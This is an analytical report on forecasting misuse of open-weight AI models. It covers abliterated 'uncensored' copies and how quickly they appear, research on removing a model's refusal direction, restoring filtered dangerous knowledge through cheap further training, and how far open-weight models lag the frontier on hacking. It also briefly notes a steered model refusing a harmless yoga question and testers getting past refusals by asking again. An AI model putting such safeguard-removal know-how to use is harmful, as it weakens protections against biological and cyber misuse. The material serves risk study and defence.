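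Whether Abliteration's models count as unguarded depends on the harm being forecast. The company told Wright that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so by a strict definition they still have some safeguards. But Wright cites a TechCrunch test in which the service agreed to write code for stealing browser passwords and to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, so the models should count as unguarded in a forecast about hacking or biology.

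Fewer people have counted services than models. Lin and colleagues looked through seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications, of which 52 ran on uncensored models. One of these reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious.

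The GitHub figures also show that people don't always pick the best model. A single family of models powers 30 percent of the applications, mainly because a developer can install it with one command. New applications also became more common in mid-2025, when installation was getting easier, months before the surge in new unguarded models. Forecasters should use the best model within reach to estimate what a novice could do, but should probably assume a more convenient, less capable one when predicting actual attacks.

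### From release to unguarded copy

The forecaster needs to know how many days pass between the release of a strong open-weight model and the appearance of an unguarded version. Both dates are easy to get wrong.

The first date should be the day the weights became public, because nobody outside the company can edit them before then. Moonshot AI began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Counting from the launch would add 11 days when outsiders could not have removed the model's safeguards.

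The second date is the day when the first working unguarded copy became available. Hugging Face records when each model was created, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found these dates accurate for uploads after 2 March 2022. Older models all carry that date, so delays calculated for them are meaningless. A publisher can also create an empty page and add the files later, so the file history is worth checking. Deleted models disappear from the site, so someone who looks months later may miss the first copy and overestimate the delay. It is better to record the available copies in the days after a release.

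Two cases from 2026 have usable dates, and both rest on commercial launches:

- *GLM-5.3.* The base model came out in August and Abliteration's version on 31 August, so the delay was at most 30 days.
- *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.* Abliteration named the exact version it had used, and the name ends in 1017. If that stands for 17 October, as seems likely, the cheaper model followed it by six days.

These are upper limits, because a hobbyist may have published a stripped copy before the company had a product to sell. They fit with Adam Hadley's report of large models stripped within days. Hadley wrote in July that nobody outside Moonshot could say what would happen to Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Stokel-Walker reports that by November a publisher on Hugging Face was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, so a model's large size does not seem to deter people from trying to remove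 its safeguards.

A delay of about a week seems a fair central estimate for a popular model, with a month as a cautious upper end. This is a guess from very few cases, all of them models that somebody wanted enough to build a business on. The delay might be much longer for an obscure model, or nobody might bother with it. Somebody working at home also has to wait for a version small enough to run on a home computer, which may never appear for the largest models. Still, an error of a few weeks is small in a forecast that covers years.

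### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a stripped model doesn't obviously break this rule, because removing a model's refusals is different from designing it for an attack. Lin and colleagues, however, treat uploading uncensored models as a violation. They also say that the company doesn't screen for such models in advance and acts only when users report them.

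In practice, Hugging Face has been inconsistent. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November the same publisher still had another GLM-5.3 without safeguards on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. A second publisher's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, was also still there, which makes it less likely that the first was removed because of its name. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and left others.

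Vague wording can't fully explain the patchy enforcement, because Hugging Face has also been inconsistent in enforcing its much clearer rules on sexual content. The policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of image models on the site designed to make pornographic pictures of female celebrities.

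Deleting a model from a hosting platform may not take it out of circulation. The account that had published the second-most repackaged models, 936 in all, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs says that copies are still circulating. Three accounts produced 52 percent of all the repackaged copies, so action against them would have a wider effect than action against the original publishers, though this doesn't settle whether platforms should act. A forecaster should keep counting a deleted model as available until there is good reason to think that the copies are gone too.

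## What a model loses when its refusals are removed

After finding the best unguarded copy that a person could run, a forecaster has to estimate how capable it is. Most published scores are for the original model, so the forecaster needs to know how much of the refusal was removed and how much ability was lost with it. For large models, the measured loss of ability is mostly small. If it were severe, unguarded copies would be far less capable than the ordinary releases, and weak capability would protect for longer.

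### Refusal as a direction

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that a particular pattern across such a list often tracks one feature of the text, such as its language or sentiment. They call the pattern a direction because the numbers work rather like map coordinates, and a feature can be stronger or weaker as a town can be further north or south.

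Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal largely depended on one direction of this kind in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the direction made them refuse far fewer, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. Abliteration builds on this finding. Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters would take less than $5 of computing.

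They also tested what else the edit changed. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 percent before the edit and 79.8 percent after it. Among the largest models of the five families they studied, the biggest drop on MMLU was 1.4 points, and changes in school mathematics ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.5. The edited Llama-3 was still far ahead of the previous generation's Llama-2 70B, which scored 63 percent on MMLU without the edit.

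TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, was an exception, and all five of these models lost between 1 and 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse, so it makes some sense that an edit aimed at refusal would affect these scores.

They call their result an existence proof, consider every measure of coherence they used flawed in some way, and don't know what the direction represents. It might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had distinct directions with a shared core. For example, refusing a request as unsafe differed from refusing one because the model lacked the ability. A model could therefore lose most of its refusals and keep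 some, so a forecaster should measure compliance on requests related to the specific harm being forecast. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer model releases and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

The fullest measurement of both numbers comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI. It covers Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. The researchers tested each model as released and again after removing its safeguards, and measured three things:

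- *Knowledge.* They used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers read off which answer the model thought most probable, so a model that would have refused still got a score.
- *Compliance.* They wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, with the help of an AI model. Another AI system judged whether each reply complied.
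- *Text quality.* A third model graded answers to 100 trivia questions, to check whether the edited models could still write a sensible reply.

The study defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to supply accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. No public test measures this directly, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so the researchers estimate it with a product:

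effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

In the biology results, the smallest Llama model as released answered 57 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and complied with 2 percent of the dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.01. One kind of safeguard removal left its knowledge unchanged but raised its compliance to 58 percent, which raised the product to about 0.33. The safety gap is the difference between the two products, 0.32. For the largest model, the product rose from about 0.03 (0.85 × 0.03) to 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80), a gap of 0.65.

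| Llama-3 model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Effective capability before | Effective capability after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The study's conclusion that the gap between a model's capability before and after removal widens with size is broadly right. The 70-billion-parameter model is an exception because it already complied with 18 percent of the requests before its refusals were removed. Capability after removal matters more for forecasting because it is what a wrongdoer gets, and it rises with each increase in model size. The gap only measures how much of that capability the safeguards had been blocking.

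The smallest Qwen model complied with 74 percent of the dangerous biology requests as released, so it had few refusals to remove. After the same kind of removal, its knowledge score fell from 51 to 45 percent and its compliance fell to 51 percent, so the attempt to remove its safeguards made it less dangerous by this measure. The largest Qwen model behaved like the large Llamas, and its score on the same measure rose from about 0.18 to 0.77.

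The product is reasonable for ranking models, but an effective capability of 0.68 doesn't mean that a model gives useful help 68 percent of the time. Between the smallest and largest Llama, knowledge rose by about half, but compliance after removal also rose by more than a third, so some of the growth in the product came from removing refusals more completely, not from greater knowledge. Some other edited versions complied with nearly every request, so their product is essentially the knowledge score. That score also overstates what weak models know. Random guessing gets 25 percent, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on the biology questions, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), so the smallest Llama's 57 percent is much less impressive than it looks.

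The researchers warn that the product may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless stand-ins. Their shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), adds that the datasets are deliberately small and may not fully reveal what a model can do, so the product could also be too low.

Removing refusals reduced text quality more than knowledge in some versions. After the removal shown in the table, the smallest Llama's score on trivia answers fell from 80 to 58 percent, while the largest model's fell only from 97 to 92. Other edited versions wrote about as well as the originals. Any loss seems to occur mainly in small models, the ones that people can run at home.

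Refusals can also disappear by accident. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama further on examples with only safe replies, its compliance with the dangerous biology requests rose from 0 to 86 percent. Businesses routinely train open-weight models further for their own purposes, so a count based on labels probably misses some models whose publishers removed the refusals unintentionally.

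### Side effects on ordinary decisions

Exam scores cover only part of a model's behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether the edit also changes decisions unrelated to refusal. The study used two recent models, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, each alongside an abliterated version by the same publisher. All four received identical briefings and instructions, and predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. They made each prediction five times, for 18 different weeks, giving 21,600 decisions in total. None of the models ever refused.

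The edited models were still more optimistic. The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often than its own. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. A rising market can't explain the result, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market, and the difference also appeared in weeks when prices fell. None of the four models showed any skill at picking shares.

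Both edited models also wrote longer justifications and used fewer words that express uncertainty, but their stated confidence changed differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by only 0.008 in the edited Gemma and rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen. If the edit simply made models less inhibited, one would expect confidence to move in the same direction in both. Fafuła concludes that an edited model is "not the base model minus refusals".

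This is one study of one task, in Polish, with edits by a single publisher, and the findings on confidence and wording were exploratory. Results about share prices are weak evidence of how an edited model behaves when someone asks about chemistry. Still, if the same tendency carried over, a novice might get less help, because the model would signal its doubts less often. Neither knowledge questions nor compliance rates would detect the difference.

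### Why the copy needs its own test

A base model's score is often good enough as a rough estimate of what a copy without refusals can do, but it can be too low or too high. It is too low if the base model refused some of the test questions, and too high if the edit that removed the refusals also damaged the model. These errors may cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to. An edit can even lower compliance, as it did in the smallest Qwen. Even official tests have sometimes left out the edited versions.

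The files that people download often differ from the original in other ways as well. Many are compressed, as the counts of repackaged copies show, and such differences affected Fafuła's own results. In an early trial, the original and edited models had been compressed differently, and the results suggested that abliteration removed a model's doubt. When Fafuła repeated the test with uncompressed models, Gemma's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction. Later, the edited Gemma turned out to have an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and collected the data again with the correct file.

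Throwing out the run was right for a study of abliteration. But a forecaster wants to know what a person gets by downloading the copy and running it. Unless that person notices the fault, they get the garbled instructions too. The best test for a forecaster therefore uses the exact file, at the compression the person's hardware requires. A researcher who wants to know what a skilled attacker could do would fix the fault first. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss went further, by teaching the model more about dangerous subjects.

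If nobody has tested the copy, a forecaster could start from the original model's score on a test that refusals can't distort, subtract a point or two for a large model and more for a small one, and widen the range of uncertainty. The size of the subtraction is a judgement based on the results of Arditi and colleagues and *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, and it could be badly wrong for an individual copy.

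### Knowledge that a model never learned

All of this assumes that the dangerous knowledge is in the weights and that refusals only keep users from reaching it. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is a reason to keep it out of the training data. If a developer does that, removing the refusals should reveal little. This is the most serious objection to treating a copy with its refusals removed as nearly as dangerous as the model it was made from would be without safeguards.

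The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One learned from unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to risky biology. The strictest filter dropped all flagged documents, or 8.4 percent of those in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A looser, two-stage filter had a small AI classifier recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and restore those it judged harmless. This two-stage filter took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

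O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, leaving out those that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they had no noticeable loss of general ability.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened those added safeguards but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

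That is a strong result for a safeguard on an open-weight model, but it has limits:

- *Supplied text.* When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. No defence they tested held up against further training combined with supplied text.
- *Stand-in questions.* The test measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not whether anyone could do harm with it.
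- *Weak models.* The models were small and had seen fairly little data, and they were not competitive with other open-weight models of their size.
- *Type of harm.* Filtering seems to suit precise scientific knowledge. It does less against general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

O'Brien and colleagues play down the problem of supplying a model with text a little, because someone who can find a document can read it without a model. This seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a novice with a stack of technical papers, who may need a model to explain and connect them.

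### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run of this size, 305 million tokens, costs about $50 in computing, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the real obstacle. Making the WMDP questions and datasets, which are fairly harmless, reportedly cost over $200,000, and collecting dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

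Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to get. They trained models that analyse proteins, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 even for the largest model. The experiment shows that an effective filter can be cheap to undo, though the result may not carry over to chatbots because these models are specialised for protein sequences.

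Other results from 2026 are more encouraging, though most use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. Restoring the medical ability took up to 13 times as much further training after filtering as after unlearning, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

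*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by training a model to be bad at the unwanted subject, at intervals throughout its main training. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make a 1-billion-parameter model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times for the smallest model tested to 20 times for the largest. This trend is promising, but 2 million tokens is still a small amount of training.

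The figures for filtering alone differ widely between experiments. Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering with 0.1 million tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Their models were smaller, the subject was different, and they measured how well a model predicted medical text, an ability that may recover long before the model can answer hard questions. No single number describes how well filtering resists tampering, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the figure from one experiment to another.

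Filtering ensures that a model hasn't learned from the excluded documents, but it doesn't determine how quickly the model could learn from them later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rearranging the parameters of the *Deep Ignorance* models, without changing their behaviour, was enough to change which of them relearned fastest. This suggests that missing knowledge was not the only reason for the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured. The result applies to particular training runs with a limited budget, and it does not show that filtering is useless.

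### What filtering changes in a forecast

Filtering matters most for the novice in the biology question. Somebody with $1,000 could pay for the computing several times over, but probably has neither the data nor the skill to use it. A professional team is more likely to get both. Once anybody publishes a restored copy, the novice can download it, and the forecaster should then count that copy instead of the filtered original.

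Outsiders also can't easily tell how well a developer has filtered its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of high costs and filtering errors in very large datasets. A developer's statement that it filters is therefore weak evidence. Testing the unguarded copy, once with relevant documents supplied and again after further training, would provide much better evidence.

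Filtering will probably protect less against hacking than against biological misuse, because much of the knowledge used in hacking is also ordinary programming knowledge, which developers want their models to have. For any kind of harm, if one developer filters carefully and another releases an equally capable model without filtering, a wrongdoer can use the second model.

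## Measuring how far open-weight models trail the frontier

The open-weight model behind an unguarded copy usually trails the best closed models by some months. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability today, the forecaster wants to know how soon people will be able to download one that good. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to about ten months. Much of that spread comes from how people measured the lag, so it helps to understand the calculation before using any estimate.

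### Subtracting the dates

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the basic rule. Take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with at least the same score

The gap is the difference in points between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on a single day. It is easy to confuse with lag, partly because people use the word "gap" for both.

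The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which suits both measurements and combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scores 152.0. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.1. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the lag was 210 days, or nearly seven months. The best closed model that June was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.5, so the gap was 10.5 points.

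Six weeks later Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which scores 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score on 5 March, so the lag was 144 days. The gap was about 5 points. As with stripped copies, the lag is measured to the day the weights became public, not the day the model launched.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. The day before Kimi K3's weights came out, the best open-weight model was still GLM-5.2, and the lag was 250 days, the age of Gemini 3 Pro. The next day, it fell to 144 days. The lag is therefore near its lowest when measured on the day a strong open-weight model is released.

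There is a further catch for a forecaster, who has a fixed level of ability in mind. Kimi K3 passed several levels at once, and people had waited longer for some of them than for others:

| Index level | First closed model to reach it | Days until Kimi K3's weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro | 251 |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 228 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 228 |
| 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 172 |
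| 157 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 144 |

The usual rule gives only the last of these, which is the shortest. The average is 205 days, or 6.7 months. If a dangerous threshold had fallen at 153, just above GLM-5.2's score, the wait would have been over eight months. Nobody knows where a threshold will fall between two open-weight releases, so the average wait seems a better starting point than the release-day lag.

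### Why eight points came out as four months

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 index points, with an interval of 0 to 14. In May 2026 it repeated the estimate for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

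Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year. At that rate, 8 points takes

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

which is nearly seven months, not four. Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

The mismatch comes mainly from the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples, even if it scores lower in the rest.

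Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months because the difference between their scores on the index, 125 and 126, was within the margin of error. If the rule had required a higher score than GPT-4's, the measured lag would have been about 16 months, ending when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B.

Epoch AI reports that a stricter rule like this would raise the May 2026 lag from four months to six. That accounts for most of the difference. The rest is probably because the two calculations average over different things. The 14 points a year is the slope of a straight line through two years of releases, while the actual frontier moves in steps and may have moved faster or slower in any five months.

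Both lags are legitimate, but they measure different things. After roughly four months, an observer can no longer be confident that the open-weight model is worse, and six or seven months is the best guess at when it is as good. Someone planning defences might reasonably prefer the earlier figure, while a forecaster who wants a central estimate should use the later one. Quoting "four months, or 8 points" as though the two were equivalent mixes up the rules.

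The number of months that a gap in points represents also changes. Models without the step-by-step reasoning that became common after September 2024 had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate, gaining 8 points would take 16 months. So when the frontier speeds up, the lag in months can shrink even if open-weight models get no closer in ability. Scores also change as new test results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in the May data and 161.7 in the September data, so both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition.

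Epoch AI calls the May gap slightly larger than the earlier one. This is weak evidence of a trend, since 4 months is well inside the earlier interval and the two estimates averaged the lag in different ways. The lag also varies a lot around these averages. Open-weight models took more than a year to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, about a month after Sonnet's release.

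### Seven lags for one model

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because so many people tested it. Its lag depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, according to Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 1 month to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
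| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, by score alone | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

yaroslavvb's figure of 3.4 months comes from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis maintains. GLM-5.2 scored nine points below Claude Fable 5 on that index.

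The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest called for an expert. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind.

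AISI also ran the models through simulated attacks on whole networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 had. It isn't clear from the results whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its separate tasks because it has fewer simulated networks and they had no active defenders.

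Together, these results put the lag on hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. Both ranges come from the same institute, so the narrowing is more believable than if they came from different sources.

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a method from human exams called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question at the same time:

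chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with that advantage succeeds about 53 percent of the time on a task where the weaker model succeeds 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent of the time where the weaker model succeeds half the time. CAISI used this method to put 35 models on one scale using 15 benchmarks, and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on hacking.

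In the same assessment, the same model trailed the frontier by six months overall and by four months in hacking. A forecaster predicting when open-weight models will reach a given level of hacking capability should use a hacking-specific lag, if one exists, rather than an overall lag.

### Public tests flatter open-weight models

Z.ai's own account implies by far the shortest lag in the table. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but also tested it on rewriting a program in another language, using a test nobody outside CAISI had seen. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. GLM-5.2 was also significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which came out more than four months earlier.

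The likely explanation is contamination, where a model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions. Developers can also improve a model specifically on the kinds of questions that well-known benchmarks ask, without copying any. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, so public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks made a rough estimate of the lag by measuring the time between a closed model first passing a score and an open-weight model passing the same score. The scores were usually spaced 5 percentage points apart. The most recent lags were about 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available.

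That is nearly a factor of two, though the higher figure may overstate the lag for ordinary private tests. OpenAI had access to questions from one of the private benchmarks, and some questions from another had passed through closed developers' systems during testing. Either could have let closed models reach a score early. To avoid leaking questions, private testers also tend to use outside companies to serve the open-weight models, and these companies sometimes serve a model with small faults that lower its score. The clocks are also biased, because the first model to pass a score may have had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at a lucky run when testers include more of them.

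Private benchmarks still consist mostly of tasks that are easy to grade, which practical work often isn't. On these benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) remark in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made closed models profitable. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration. But a would-be wrongdoer needs a useful model, and if the paper is even roughly right, open-weight models were not at their most useful when they looked closest to the frontier.

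### Models that testers never see, and models they don't push

Companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can only include models with enough public results. The real frontier is therefore ahead of the measured one, so the measured lag is too short. A forecaster can still add that lag to the date a company released a model that crossed a threshold, because it was measured between released models. The lag has to be longer if the forecast starts from the date a company first saw the ability in an internal model.

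Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes open-weight models seem further behind than they are. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out all that a model can do, and testers often know less about how to do this for an open-weight model than its developer does. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capability, and says that it probably underestimates them slightly as a result.

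Running a model for longer can improve its results far more than a better prompt. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured how long a hacking task each model could handle, based on the time the task would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus Research also estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by 5.7 months.

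AISI gave all models the same token limit, so its tests don't account for differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. For an attacker on a fixed budget, the lag may therefore be shorter than it appears in the tests. However, extra runs won't help with a step the model can't do, which might be why GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11.

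### When the frontier jumps

A sudden advance by a closed model widens the capability gap on the day of its release. The time lag doesn't change at first, because the best open-weight model still matches the same older closed model. The lag grows later only if open-weight developers take unusually long to match the advance. A lag measured soon after a sudden advance therefore reflects how quickly open-weight developers matched earlier, smaller ones.

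By July 2026, AISI had recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April. It warned that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag for open-weight models did not predict whether they would match these jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building working exploits.

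By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had provided a newer measurement. It used an index of hacking ability and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months before. The apparent increase in the lag since July may be due to the date from which it was counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result as matching the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", which counts back from October, about seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights. If the lag was measured that way, it was closer to 5 months on release day, well within AISI's range, and the result is weak evidence on whether the April jumps have held open-weight models back.

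Other figures from the autumn are mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, from 3 December, which puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lower figure is the relevant one, because a wrongdoer can choose the better model. It is shorter than most earlier estimates, but it comes from a single strong model, and the next figure could easily be higher.

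Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. In this data, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so over 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or about 1.74. When the best open-weight model can manage a seven-hour task, the best closed one can manage a task of about twelve hours.

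Mozilla also finds that the open-weight models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. It seems more likely that one of the fitted lines is wrong than that the lag will disappear that soon. For a forecast over the next year or two, it is safer to assume that the lag will vary between about 3 and 10 months than that it will steadily shrink or grow.

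### Nobody timed the unguarded copies

All these lags apply to models as their developers released them. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models when it measured capability, but it left every model's refusal training in place and states that it tested no abliterated versions.

Because of this omission, it is unclear whether refusals lowered GLM-5.2's scores and how much removing them would damage the model. Refusals probably had little effect on the hacking results. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits, and AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

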